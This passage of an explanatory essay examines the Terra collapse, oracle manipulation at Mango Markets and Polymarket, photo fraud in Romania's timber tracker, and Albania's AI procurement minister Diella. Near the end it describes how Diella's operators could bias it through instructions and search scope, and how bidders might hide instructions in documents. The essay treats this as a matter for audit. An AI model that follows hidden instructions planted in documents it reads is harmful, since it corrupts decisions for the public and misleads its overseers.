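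All UST holders could see the same public ledger. In the earlier version of their paper, Liu and colleagues say that this made the run faster, because large holders could watch one another leave. Small savers mostly lacked the time or skill to follow 12 billion UST moving among thousands of accounts. Although the ledger was public, it mainly helped people who employed someone to read it, much as an early warning may help insiders at other depositors' expense in an ordinary bank run.

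The researchers think it unlikely that a single party brought Terra down by manipulating the market. The sale of 85 million UST attracted much suspicion, but it was less than 0.5% of the supply. It could start a run only because so many other holders already had reasons to leave.

### Why it took days

In theory, a doomed currency should collapse at once. If traders can see that a flood of new LUNA is coming, they should refuse to pay more than the final price today. Uhlig (2022), in *A Luna-tic Stablecoin Crash*, explains the gradual fall by supposing that at every moment there is some chance that the run will stop and business will return to normal. If *p* is the chance of a recovery in the next hour and *R* is LUNA's price after a recovery, then

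price now = *p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × price in an hour if the run goes on.

Suppose LUNA is at $20, a recovery would take it to $60, and the chance of one is 10% each hour. If today's price equals the expected price an hour later, then 20 = 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × the price without a recovery, which gives $15.56. After a second hour without a recovery the price is $10.62, and after a third it is $5.13. The price falls every hour without a recovery, even though investors are acting rationally. In the full model, redemptions also keep adding to the supply of LUNA, which lowers the price that a recovery could restore.

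UST holders in the model redeem when the chance that Terra will eventually stop redemptions rises above a personal limit. Uhlig infers these limits from the data and finds that most holders waited until the chance was high. About 60% of UST was still in circulation when redemptions stopped. But the model assumes that the people who stayed had considered this risk. The smallest accounts were adding deposits during the run, which suggests that some holders had misjudged it or weren't paying attention.

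Redemptions had by then multiplied LUNA's supply by 19,000, according to Uhlig. Qureshi gives the totals as 345 million tokens before the run and 6.5 trillion after it. Someone who owned 1% of all LUNA on 8 May and kept it would have owned about one two-millionth of the supply five days later.

### The people behind the algorithm

The algorithm had human help during the run. In January 2022 Kwon had announced the Luna Foundation Guard, a non-profit that would hold a reserve to defend UST. By 6 May it owned about 80,300 bitcoin and $50 million in other stablecoins. On 9 May Kwon tweeted "Deploying more capital - steady lads". The foundation and Terraform spent almost the whole reserve, about $2.5 billion, on buying UST and LUNA. This was less than 14 cents for each UST in existence, and traders knew it. When traders learned that the foundation was moving bitcoin to an exchange, they also expected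 it to sell, which lowered the price of bitcoin and of LUNA with it.

According to the US Attorney's Office, Kwon controlled the supposedly independent foundation, made large financial decisions without its governing council, and misappropriated hundreds of millions of dollars of its assets.

Terra's validators, the companies that ran the blockchain, voted to remove the daily limit on swaps because it was holding up redemptions. This helped people who wanted to swap UST, but it also sped up the creation of LUNA, which the market could no longer absorb. Few depositors used the swap, because the fees were high and nobody could be sure what LUNA would fetch by the time it reached an exchange. Liu and colleagues traced at most 700 million of the 12 billion UST in Anchor to it. Depositors mostly sold their UST at a loss to specialist traders, who swapped it. One large depositor, the trading firm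 Alameda Research, did use the swap. It had close ties to the exchange FTX, where it could sell the LUNA.

The newly issued LUNA also put control of the blockchain at risk, because each token carried a vote. Anyone who redeemed UST received new votes, and the falling price made votes cheaper for everybody else. Qureshi writes that anyone could have taken over the chain for a few million dollars. Neutron later lost its money to this kind of purchase. Terraform swapped a large amount of its own UST for LUNA to keep its share of the votes. The validators then halted the blockchain, and on 13 May redemptions ended.

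Qureshi argues that Terra should have stopped redemptions much earlier and negotiated repayment with UST holders, as an insolvent borrower would. This might have saved some of the blockchain's value. But it would have broken the one promise UST was based on, and Uhlig's model suggests that if holders had known Terra would suspend redemptions early, more of them would have had reason to leave before the suspension.

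### The recovery that the algorithm did not make

UST had already survived one crisis in May 2021, when China announced a crackdown on cryptocurrencies, LUNA fell from $16 to $4, and UST dropped below 92 cents. It returned to a dollar within days. Kwon said the algorithm had restored the price by itself, and later investors could point to the episode as proof that the design worked.

The US Attorney's Office calls this a lie. It says that after the algorithm failed, Kwon made a deal with executives of a trading firm, which bought millions of dollars' worth of UST to push the price back up. Liu and colleagues identify the firm as Jump Trading. They cite a lawsuit in which the Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Jump bought a net total of more than 62 million UST between 23 and 27 May, and that Terraform compensated it with heavily discounted tokens. The blockchain also shows that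 Terraform made nearly all the swaps of UST for LUNA that week. Liu and colleagues presume that the company kept the new LUNA instead of selling it, and so did not push LUNA's price down further.

In 2021 anyone could examine the swap program and the ledger, but not a private agreement between two companies. The secrecy helped the rescue work, because savers took the price recovery as a sign of strength. A year later traders were watching the foundation's accounts and could compare the reserve with the amount of UST in Anchor. By then the market for UST was about nine times as large, so repeating the 2021 rescue would have cost far more.

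The rescue was one of several deceptions. Kwon had claimed that Chai, a Korean payments app, processed billions of dollars through Terra. But Chai used ordinary payment networks, and Terraform ran a program that copied its transactions onto the blockchain, creating an unalterable record of payments that had never taken place there. Kwon also said that he and Terraform had no part in governing Mirror, a Terra service for trading imitation shares, while secretly controlling it and using trading programs to manipulate its prices.

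A New York jury found Terraform and Kwon liable for civil fraud in April 2024, and the case ended with a penalty of about $4.4 billion. Kwon, who had been arrested in Montenegro with a fraudulent passport, pleaded guilty to criminal charges in August 2025. On 11 December a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison, calling his crime "a fraud on an epic, generational scale" (Reuters, *TerraUSD creator Do Kwon sentenced to 15 years*, 2025). *Terraform Labs' Do Kwon Gets 15 Years in Prison in the US* (Shome, 2025) reports that South Korean authorities are also pursuing fraud charges.

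The court ordered Kwon to forfeit just over $19 million, about five cents for every $100 investors lost. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Kwon, 23 Cr. 151 (PAE) (Terraform Labs Fraud)* lists the forfeited property and Terraform's bankruptcy as two possible sources of compensation for victims.

Todd Snyder, the administrator of that bankruptcy, has pursued the trading firms to recover more money. Bloomberg Law's *Jump Trading Faces $4 Billion Terraform Administrator Suit* (2025) reports that he sued Jump for $4 billion in December 2025, alleging that it had profited illegally from Terraform's collapse and helped accelerate it. He also alleges that both companies hid the 2021 rescue to protect Jump's investment in LUNA, according to DL News. Jump replied in March 2026 that the claims lacked detail and came too late. In a separate case, a court ruled that Jump must face most of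 the claims in a proposed class action by investors, according to Law360's *Jump Trading Must Face Terraform Stablecoin Fraud Claims*. The court has not decided whether those claims are true.

In his other suit, filed in February 2026, Snyder accuses the trading firm Jane Street of selling 85 million UST on inside information that an employee, a former Terraform intern, had obtained from Terraform. DL News' *Jane Street dismisses insider trading allegations over role in $40bn Terra collapse* reports the firm's answer that it sold ten minutes after the supposedly secret information had become visible to the market. Law360's *Snyder v. Jane Street Group, LLC et al* records that Snyder urged the court in June not to dismiss the case. The blockchain shows to the minute when the UST moved, but it can't establish whether Jane Street had inside information. The suit could succeed without overturning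 the finding that no single party caused the run, since a trader can have a tip about a collapse that was coming anyway.

### Bad settings or a bad design

One can still defend algorithmic stablecoins after Terra's failure by arguing that Terraform chose the wrong settings. Qureshi calls Anchor the "cardinal sin". Without Anchor's 20% yield, UST would have grown more slowly, fewer people would have held it only for the interest, and LUNA might have been worth many times as much as UST. If LUNA is worth twenty times as much, the formula above gives 95 cents on the dollar even when everyone redeems at once. Liu and colleagues also accept that the swap could in principle survive large redemptions if LUNA had enough value behind it and its buyers had already priced in the dilution.

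The 2021 crash came close to testing this defence, and the result counts against it. UST's supply was then only about 2 billion, and Anchor was two months old. LUNA lost three-quarters of its value, enough to cut a cushion of four dollars of LUNA per UST to one dollar. The peg broke and needed a secret rescue. The test was imperfect because Anchor was already paying close to 20%, and some people blamed the break on the low daily limit on swaps. But raising that limit did not save UST in 2022, when faster redemptions just produced more LUNA.

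Better settings could have made a run less likely, and a smaller UST would have done less damage, but UST would still have relied on LUNA for support. Much of LUNA's value came from speculation and from people's expectation that UST would succeed, so doubts about UST also reduced the value of LUNA. Liu and colleagues cite two theoretical studies that similarly find that stablecoins without outside collateral can withstand small shocks but are vulnerable to runs after large ones.

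Classic economic models show that ordinary banks are vulnerable to runs too, so this weakness alone doesn't make the design unsound. But a bank's mortgages keep most of their value when its depositors panic, because the homeowners still owe the money. Central banks can lend against such assets, and governments insure the deposits. Terraform tried to fill the central bank's role with a bitcoin reserve, but bitcoin's price fell along with LUNA's.

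To limit UST to a small fraction of LUNA's value, someone would have had to turn customers away during a boom and decide what to do when LUNA's price suddenly fell, which is much of a central banker's job. Qureshi blamed Anchor, but still expected the crash to end stablecoins of this design. The price of Dai, another stablecoin meant to work without a bank, often strayed from a dollar until its backing included stablecoins that companies support with traditional assets.

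## False inputs at Mango Markets, Polymarket and Romania's timber tracker

Terra's swap program took LUNA's price from an oracle, so Terra charged a fee to discourage traders from manipulating that price. Any program that relies on outside information can follow its rules perfectly and still pay the wrong person if outsiders control that information.

A program on a blockchain can't look up a fact for itself. Every computer that keeps the ledger reruns the program and has to get the same result. If each one checked a price separately, they would get slightly different answers because they would check at different moments. Somebody therefore has to put one answer on the ledger, and the program treats that answer as true. Programmers call this the oracle problem. Ordinary institutions have it too. A pension office, for example, relies on whoever reports deaths.

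### Mango Markets and a price made to order

Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain. Customers could borrow against everything in their accounts, including paper profits on open bets. To value those bets, the program averaged prices from three outside exchanges. In October 2022 a trader, Avraham Eisenberg, emptied the platform by raising the price of MNGO, its governance token, which few people traded.

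The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, sued him three months later, and the SEC followed. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2023) and the SEC's *Complaint* (2023) describe the trades in detail. Both give only the regulators' side, but Eisenberg publicly defended the trades as legal rather than denying that he made them. He used perpetual futures, bets on a price with no closing date. If the price rises, the seller owes the buyer the increase.

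1. Eisenberg put $5 million into each of two anonymous accounts. One sold the other perpetual futures on 488 million MNGO at 3.82 cents each, a position of about $19 million.
2. He then bought MNGO itself, mainly on the exchanges that the oracle read. In about 20 minutes he bought some 4.5 million tokens, and the price on Mango rose to 54 cents.
3. The account that had bought the futures now showed a profit of 488 million × ($0.54 − $0.0382), or about $245 million.
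4. He borrowed about $114 million against that profit, which was almost everything Mango had to lend, and withdrew it. MNGO soon fell to about 2 cents.

His bet covered about a hundred times as many tokens as he bought, so he had to overpay for relatively few tokens, while each extra cent on the price added $4.9 million to his paper profit. On one exchange, about $75,000 of purchases raised the price more than tenfold.

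The profit was also impossible to collect, because the seller who owed him $245 million was his own second account, which held $5 million. When that account ran out of money, Mango's other customers bore the loss.

Fortune (2022) reported that Mango and the security firm OtterSec both said the oracle had not malfunctioned. It had passed on prices that people were actually paying. The program went wrong by using the price of a few small trades to value a position almost as large as the circulating supply of about 500 million tokens. Nobody could have sold that position at anything like 54 cents a token.

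### The settlement vote

Eisenberg then asked Mango's DAO to let him keep more than half of the money and to promise not to pursue a criminal investigation. He voted for this first proposal with about 33 million MNGO that he had taken in the raid, but it needed roughly 100 million votes and failed, according to the law firm McMillan. Many retellings wrongly say he passed the deal with his own tokens.

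A second deal passed, under which Eisenberg returned about $67 million and kept $47 million as a "bug bounty", the reward software projects pay to people who report flaws. Mango's published rules capped bounties at $1 million and excluded anyone who had already exploited the flaw. The Block's *Mango Markets community set to approve $47 million deal with hacker* found no sign that he had voted on this deal from his main wallets.

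The SEC's complaint describes a seven-member Upgrade Council that could change Mango's software without asking token holders. After the raid, the council shut the platform down, and some of its members negotiated with Eisenberg. Two who had taken part in the talks then cast 53% of all the votes on the deal. Their intervention helped customers, who got most of their money back with another $25 million from Mango's treasury. But only five to ten accounts voted on a typical proposal, so two people could nearly always have decided the outcome of a community vote.

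### Whether anyone lied

On 15 October Eisenberg identified himself on Twitter and wrote that his team had carried out "legal open market actions, using the protocol as designed", even if the developers had not foreseen all the consequences of their settings. Token holders had promised not to pursue him, but their promise did not bind prosecutors, and police arrested him in December.

A New York jury convicted him in April 2024 of wire fraud, commodities fraud and commodities manipulation. Bloomberg's *Crypto Trader's Fraud Conviction Undercuts Exchange Code Defense* (2024) quotes the lawyer Jonathan Schmalfeld, who doubted that the fraud law fitted the case, saying "He didn't even lie to the machine."

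Judge Arun Subramanian largely agreed in May 2025 and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, the judge found that Mango had no terms of service and never required users to promise repayment. "There was just the word 'borrow,'" he wrote, adding that the designers could as easily have labelled the button "access collateral". He also found that Eisenberg had not misstated the value of his collateral, because the platform measured it itself.

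The judge also vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the charges in the wrong district, since Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico. The government could therefore try him again on those counts, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

Supporters of "code is law" celebrated the ruling, but it is narrower than the slogan. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that the court let Mango's design define what its users could expect of one another on Mango. The court judged the purchases on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market instead. By the judge's reasoning, a few lines of ordinary terms requiring repayment might have saved the wire fraud conviction. Mango's customers had less legal protection because the platform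 had tried to use software in place of a contract.

Prosecutors appealed. In a brief of 22 December 2025 they argued that "borrow" means taking something one intends to repay, and that under Mango's user guide borrowers were supposed to pay interest and keep their accounts healthy. They also argued that Mango's algorithm was not special, since banks approve loans by computer too, and people could pause Mango's software and did. I find the prosecutors' reading of "borrow" more persuasive than the judge's, though a user guide is weaker evidence of a promise than a signed agreement. No appeal ruling seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Eisenberg was meanwhile serving a four-year sentence for an unrelated crime, and Mango Labs, a company behind the platform, had sued him for the $47 million, according to Decrypt's *Mango Markets Attacker Urges Court to Let Him Keep Hacked Funds*.

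### Polymarket's vote on a minerals deal

Polymarket is a betting platform where people trade shares that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a share costing 9 cents implies a 9% chance. Exchanges publish prices every second, but no feed answers some of the questions Polymarket has to settle, such as whether two governments have reached an agreement.

Fortune (2024) describes how Polymarket settled its bets at the time. Someone proposed an outcome through UMA, a separate service that acted as Polymarket's oracle. Anyone could dispute the proposal within two hours by putting up a bond, and holders of UMA's token then voted on the answer. An obvious result takes little effort to settle this way, because a frivolous objector can expect to lose the bond. The process worked in November 2024 for the American presidential election, on which traders had staked $3.6 billion.

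Traders had put $7 million into a Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April 2025. Between 24 and 25 March the price of "yes" rose from 9% to 100%, according to The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet’s resolution* (2025), and the market paid out on "yes" although Ukraine had not officially agreed to a deal.

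Many users blamed a single large holder of UMA tokens. The best-known figure comes from a security researcher, Vladimir S., whose post on X was quoted by Cointelegraph. He said one person cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, or 25% of the votes. Another report, *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*, points instead to an account with about 1.3 million tokens, and found that nobody seemed to have made much money from the result. It is well established that the answer was wrong, but not that one rich voter manipulated the vote to take the money.

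Even if the 25% figure is right, other people must have supplied the rest of the majority. UMA's incentives may help explain why they did. It rewards voters who end up in the majority and penalises the rest, on the theory that honest people will converge on the truth. Suppose a voter gains one token for siding with the majority and loses one otherwise. She knows no deal exists but thinks there is a 60% chance that "yes" will win. Voting "yes" earns her 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 tokens on average, and voting "no" loses her the same amount. A large holder whose opinion is known can therefore sway people who disagree with him. Since accounts are anonymous, any of these voters may also have a bet on the question they are judging.

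Polymarket conceded that the market had settled too soon, because no deal had been confirmed. But it refused refunds, saying this was not a "market failure", Cryptonewz reports. It asked users for suggestions and promised clearer rules. Clearer rules would help with ambiguous questions, but this one had a fairly clear answer and the voters still got it wrong.

Token holders were still settling disputes at the end of the year. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a market on whether Polymarket would launch its American platform by the end of December. The company had opened the platform to a small group of testers in November. Traders disagreed over whether that counted as going "live", and the question went to a blockchain vote. The dispute could arise without anyone lying, because traders could agree on what Polymarket had done and still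 disagree about what "live" meant.

### Photographs of photographs in Romania

Romania's timber tracker, SUMAL, also depends on reports from outside, though it doesn't run on a blockchain. A law passed in 2021 requires every truckload of wood to have a record in the system and photographs. Inspectors can use the photographs to compare the declared volume and species with what is on the truck. A previous environment minister called the system a "case study for the European Commission", and it became the basis for a system planned in Gabon.

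SUMAL could check that a driver had uploaded a picture, but not that the picture showed that load, or any wood at all. OCCRP's *The Simple Fraud Undermining Europe’s Most Sophisticated Timber Tracing System* (April 2024) reported that SUMAL had accepted photographs of tyres, office chairs and what looked like a drinking party. The more useful trick was to photograph an old picture of wood displayed on another phone. The software treated the result as a new picture, and the shipment became legal on paper.

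OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, examined more than 20,000 images from over 7,000 trips by Silva Logistic, a company owned by the Austrian panel maker Kronospan. The public can see each photograph for only 72 hours, so reporters checked for new ones every three days for months. They found 244 trips, carrying about 3,000 cubic metres of wood, with apparently copied photographs, and more than 200 others with no picture of the wood. A forensic expert agreed about most of the copies but could not reach a firm conclusion on 60 trips.

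OCCRP's Romanian partner, RISE Project, found 61 suspect transports by two trucks belonging to another company. Drivers used one photograph in December 2022 and again in February, April and May 2023.

A fake photograph doesn't prove that the wood was stolen. Kronospan blamed drivers' carelessness or ignorance and said it had checked where its wood came from. One supplier said his driver had been in a hurry. These explanations may be true in many cases, but the police told OCCRP that "professional" operators frequently used the method to move illegal wood. Between April 2022 and December 2023, the authorities found 2,400 cases nationwide, confiscated about $1.6 million of wood and issued about $2 million in fines. OCCRP chose Silva because it is one of Romania's biggest transport firms and because Kronospan's supply chain is well documented. It thought Silva was almost certainly not the worst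 offender, so the company's rate of roughly one problem trip in sixteen isn't a reliable estimate for the whole country.

The penalties were too weak to make up for the missing check. A police source said that Silva had received 49 citations, with fines totalling 1,200 euros. That is less than 3 euros for each of the 440 or more problem trips that reporters found in a comparable period. The law also held the wrong party liable, since the haulier took the photographs but the company that supplied the wood was responsible for violations. When police stopped a Silva truck in May 2023, the supplier paid about $650 and lost the load, while Silva paid nothing.

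There is little evidence that SUMAL has been fixed. In November 2023 the environment ministry invited bids for an 8.9-million-euro network of cameras that would read number plates and compare passing trucks with SUMAL's records. The government also proposed tougher penalties. A trial of AI image checking caught chairs and faces but missed photographs of real wood. Newer models would probably do better, but drivers had already started to photograph printed pictures and apply filters. A later OCCRP report, *Romania's Logging Industry Continues to Cheat the Timber Tracing System*, said that SUMAL still failed to detect duplicates. In September 2025, *Full and timely EUDR implementation needed to safeguard Romania’s forests*, by the campaign group Bruno Manser Fonds, still listed loopholes.

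One of the loopholes is that wood bought from another EU country need not appear in SUMAL until it reaches the buyer's warehouse, so a truck can cross Romania with only the seller's invoice. WWF-Romania's *The fraud discovered in Suceava reveals the second breach in SUMAL 2.0* describes how forest inspectors seized 13,500 cubic metres from a company that used this loophole. That is more than four times the volume in all of Silva's suspect trips, and perfect image recognition would have missed it because the loophole doesn't involve photographs.

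### Better reports, and who controls them

Designers have several ways to make false inputs harder to supply. Each has a price, and each gives somebody new power over the result.

| Remedy | Main cost | Who gains authority |
|---|---|---|
| Several sources | Little protection if one person can influence them all | Whoever chooses the sources |
| Delay or averaging over time | The program reacts late to real changes | Whoever sets the length |
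| Appeal to people | Time, and disputes over who may judge | The judges, whether token holders, a company or a court |
| Physical inspection | Staff and travel | The inspectors |

Mango already drew its MNGO price from three exchanges. At the peak, the token cost about 13 cents on one, 45 on another and 91 on the third. If the program had used only the lowest price, Eisenberg's paper profit would still have been 488 million × ($0.13 − $0.0382), or about $45 million, far more than the $5 million in the account that owed it. Adding exchanges helps only if moving the price on all of them costs more than an attacker would gain, and for a thinly traded token it may not.

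Averaging the price over time would have worked much better. If Mango had used a 24-hour average and Eisenberg had held the price at 54 cents for 20 minutes, the average would have risen from 3.82 cents to about 4.5, giving him a profit of about $3.4 million. His second account could have paid that in full, so he would have won only his own money and lost whatever he overpaid for the tokens. But the average would also be slow to reflect a crash. An hour after a token lost half its value, the program would still count it at 98% of the old price, and borrowers could take out loans against value that no longer existed. A cap on how much anyone may borrow against a thinly traded token avoids this problem, though it turns away some honest borrowers.

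Appeals suit questions that need judgment, such as what "live" means. But UMA's vote was already an appeal, and its judges were anonymous, could bet on the outcome and answered to nobody. Polymarket could have decided disputes itself, but it could hardly have ruled impartially on the bet about its own launch. It could also have appointed a panel of named people with no bets. Named judges can be sued or shamed, but someone must choose and pay them.

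Someone eventually has to inspect the timber trucks. Inspectors can't check every one, since Romania has millions of timber transports a year and the forest guard already lacked the staff to review the pictures, but they don't need to if the penalty is large enough. According to the figures for Silva, police caught at most about one problem trip in nine. A fine near the legal maximum of $2,000 would raise the average cost of a faked trip from about $3 to more than $200 without extra inspectors. Parliament would first have to make hauliers liable for their own photographs. Larger fines would also give drivers more reason to bribe the officers who stop them, so the inspectors would need checking too, for instance by a second team sent at random to trucks that the first has passed.

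## Albania's AI minister for public procurement

Romania's timber tracker stored reports for inspectors to act on, whereas Albania's AI system, Diella, was supposed to decide for itself who received public money and make tenders wholly free of corruption. On 11 September 2025 Edi Rama presented his new cabinet to a Socialist Party assembly and named Diella, until then a chatbot, as minister for public procurement, which covers the state's buying of goods, building work and services. Reuters' *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025) reported that Diella would "manage and award all public tenders". *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, described the job as assessing each bid independently and objectively.

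Rama had reasons to make a bold promise. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the European Commission has repeatedly named corrupt procurement as a major obstacle. When Rama made the announcement, Tirana Times noted that several former ministers were in prison or on trial. The mayor of the capital was also in jail.

A week later Diella told parliament through a video avatar that it was "not here to replace people, but to help them", according to Fortune (2025). Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. The lawyer Sokol Hazizaj told DW that an AI minister has no basis in Albania's constitution, since a minister must be a physical person who answers to citizens. The decree making Rama responsible for Diella at least gave citizens a person to hold to account.

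### How to rig a tender

Suppose a ministry wants a computer system that a competent company would supply for €1 million. Officials and a favoured company could arrange to pay almost twice as much in four steps:

1. **The limit price.** Officials ask three companies what the system should cost. The companies answer €1.8 million, €2 million and €2.2 million, and the average becomes the most that the state will pay.
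2. **The specification.** Officials require the contractor's staff to hold security certificates, which the favoured company has and most others lack.
3. **The evaluation.** The favoured company bids €1.95 million and an outsider bids €1.1 million. The outsider has no certificates, so the officials disqualify it.
4. **The appeal.** The outsider complains that the requirement was unnecessary, and someone bribes or frightens it into withdrawing.

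The file then shows a winner who met every requirement and bid €50,000 under the limit. An AI that read the bids and applied the rules as written would have picked the same winner, because the rules required it to exclude the outsider.

| Step | What an AI could see in the bids | What else it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Limit price | Bids just under the limit | Prices of similar work elsewhere |
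| Specification | One requirement that excludes most bidders | The reason for the requirement |
| Evaluation | Similar bids that officials scored differently | Very little |
| Appeal | Nothing | The reason for the withdrawal |

An AI would help most with evaluating bids. Officials have discretion in deciding whether a company meets the conditions, and software that applied the conditions the same way to every bidder would make favouritism harder. Other countries have had some success with simpler electronic tendering.

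The limit price is harder to fix. Albanian officials calculate it by averaging companies' estimates, according to *Secret tenders, violence and kidnappings* (2025), a Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) investigation published in English by Tirana Times. The same companies later bid, so they gain by inflating their estimates. Mango Markets had a similar weakness, since the trader who profited from a high token price could also raise it.

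If two companies estimate €2 million and an honest one estimates €1 million, averaging sets the limit at €1.67 million. Using the lowest estimate would set it at €1 million, so one honest company would be enough. But officials choose which companies to ask and could leave out the honest one, and a limit below the real cost would attract no bids. An AI could instead look up what the state paid for similar systems, but if officials had rigged most of those tenders too, €2 million would look like the normal price.

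### From chatbot to minister

Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the portal where citizens apply for official documents. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with Microsoft. According to anticor.world (2025), they built it in the agency's AI incubator using Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. The first version answered questions in text and guided people through online forms. A few months later it gained a voice and an avatar, a woman in traditional northern Albanian dress. The actor Anila Bisha has since sued the government, alleging that it used her face and voice without permission. The government denies this.

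Local media also linked the project to the Tony Blair Institute, a consultancy founded by the former British prime minister. The institute had presented a "Diella 2.0" and a coming "3.0" as part of its own work. DW reported that after the appointment the government gave no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision. U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, wrote that the full extent of Diella's abilities was unknown.

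Helping someone find the right form is useful, and it may even remove a chance for a clerk to ask for a bribe. It is a long way from awarding a road contract, and the government's own statements put that work in the future:

| Date | What the government said |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2025 | Diella will manage and award all public tenders |
| 18 September 2025 | Diella is there to help people, not replace them |
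| September 2026 | AI should become part of procurement by autumn 2027 |
| 10 November 2026 | The aim is procurement entirely by AI |
| 17 November 2026 | AI will support every stage, and people will make the decisions |

The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, gave the target of autumn 2027 at the signing of an agreement, as reported in the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. Under the agreement, UNOPS, the United Nations' procurement and projects office, would give six months of technical help to the state's new central purchasing body. The target suggests that Diella was not yet choosing contractors.

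The two November statements are a week apart. 24 ore's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* reported Rama saying in Paris that Albania was aiming for public procurement done entirely with AI. Back in Tirana, he presented a plan in which people would still make the decisions, and said the state was now ready to start building the new electronic procurement system. The statements are compatible if software prepares everything and an official signs at the end, but the 2025 announcement had promised that no official would choose the winner.

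Rama also announced a second AI, Gjoni, which will take on some procurement tasks alongside Diella. Kokonozi (2026), in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, calls it a virtual assistant, a more modest title than minister.

### The case against AKSHI's leadership

On 16 December 2025 SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, took action against eight people over contracts at AKSHI. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, were placed under house arrest. Prosecutors suspect both of belonging to a criminal group led by the businessmen Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, who at first evaded arrest. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports that 19 tenders are under investigation, with a combined ceiling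 of about €59 million.

The alleged methods closely follow the steps above. Prosecutors say officials inflated tender values and picked the winners in advance. Officials also allegedly declared some tenders secret so that only companies with security certificates could compete. BIRN describes one such tender for the Civil Aviation Authority, in which the contractor's staff needed clearance even though neither the data nor the site was classified. Other businessmen allegedly took part as sham competitors. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), citing OCCRP's findings, reports that prosecutors also accuse officials of taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes.

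One competitor had repeatedly underbid the favoured companies and appealed against AKSHI's criteria and decisions. According to BIRN, men posing as investigators kidnapped him on the morning of 12 August 2025, drove him to the old road from Tirana to Elbasan, and threatened him and his family until he agreed to withdraw his appeals. Thirty days later, Rama introduced an AI minister that would be immune to intimidation. That immunity would not have protected this man, because the kidnappers could make him withdraw his appeals without intimidating whoever scored the bids.

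The companies also reported unusually high profit margins. Soft & Solution, which Beqiraj bought in 2021, made a profit of almost €11 million on revenue of nearly €18 million in 2024. Agasi founded EA Solutions in September 2023 with about €10 of capital. By the end of December it had declared revenue of 242 million lek (more than €2 million), 95.7% of it profit. Prosecutors suspect that it did no real work and existed to pass money from Soft & Solution to Agasi.

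A company used only to move the proceeds does not have to appear in any bid, so an AI that read only bids would miss it. An AI with access to company accounts would probably flag it immediately. But EA Solutions had filed its figures with the state's business register, where an official could also have spotted the problem with simple arithmetic. Better detection would have helped only if the warning had reached someone willing to act on it, and the people running the agency were among the suspects.

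The investigation has since grown. French police arrested Beqiraj on 24 July 2026, after he flew a light aircraft into restricted airspace near a nuclear power station, and Albanian police arrested Agasi on 26 August. A court ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, but an appeals court overturned part of the order. According to fax.al's *Dosja e AKSHI-t*, five people and five companies asked the High Court in September to lift the seizures.

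By October a former head of the intelligence service, Vlora Hyseni, was under house arrest over her links to Agasi. Tirana Times' *Albania’s Former Spy Chief Faces New Corruption and Money Laundering Investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors were considering organised crime charges against her. Meanwhile, the measures against Karçanaj had become lighter. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!* reports that she had to report to prosecutors twice a month, and she was still doing so in early November. On 3 December, 24 ore's *Gjykata e Lartë ‘vulos’ arrestin me burg për Uljan Shpatarakun* reported the latest decision, in which the High Court refused to release a former police official whom officers had found in a car with Agasi.

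These remain allegations. Prosecutors had brought preliminary charges but had not indicted anyone by mid-August 2026, and reports from October and November still describe an investigation. A former deputy prime minister, Arben Ahmetaj, has also claimed that Agasi coordinated criminal groups on Rama's behalf. That claim is separate from SPAK's case, and no court has established it. The contracts to develop Diella are not among the suspect tenders.

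### Who would run the minister

The case is relevant because AKSHI both built Diella and runs the portal it works on. According to Alfapress, the *New York Times* asked in January 2026 whether an AI minister's makers could program it to ignore evidence of corruption or rely on inaccurate data.

They could probably do it without changing the underlying model. A chatbot of this kind works from written instructions and whatever documents its operator lets it search. Someone at the agency could leave the register of company owners out of the search, or add an instruction to treat security certificates as compulsory. Diella would then exclude the cheaper bidder every time and explain the decision politely and accurately. Bidders might also try to mislead it by hiding instructions in their documents.

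The government says Diella's decisions will be auditable. Audits would help only if auditors could see the system's instructions and knew which records it had not searched. They could also remove the companies' names from a finished tender and check whether the system still picked the same winner. A stronger test would be to run it on tenders that courts had already found to be rigged and count how many it flagged.

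The auditors would also have to be independent of the people they were checking. AKSHI reports directly to the prime minister, as Anliker writes in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*. Rama also leads the government whose ministries award many of the contracts. Three of the five points of control (running the system, amending it and overriding it) therefore fall under the prime minister. This would be a weakness even if everyone at AKSHI were innocent, because a later government would inherit the same arrangement.

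### The bribe that never happened

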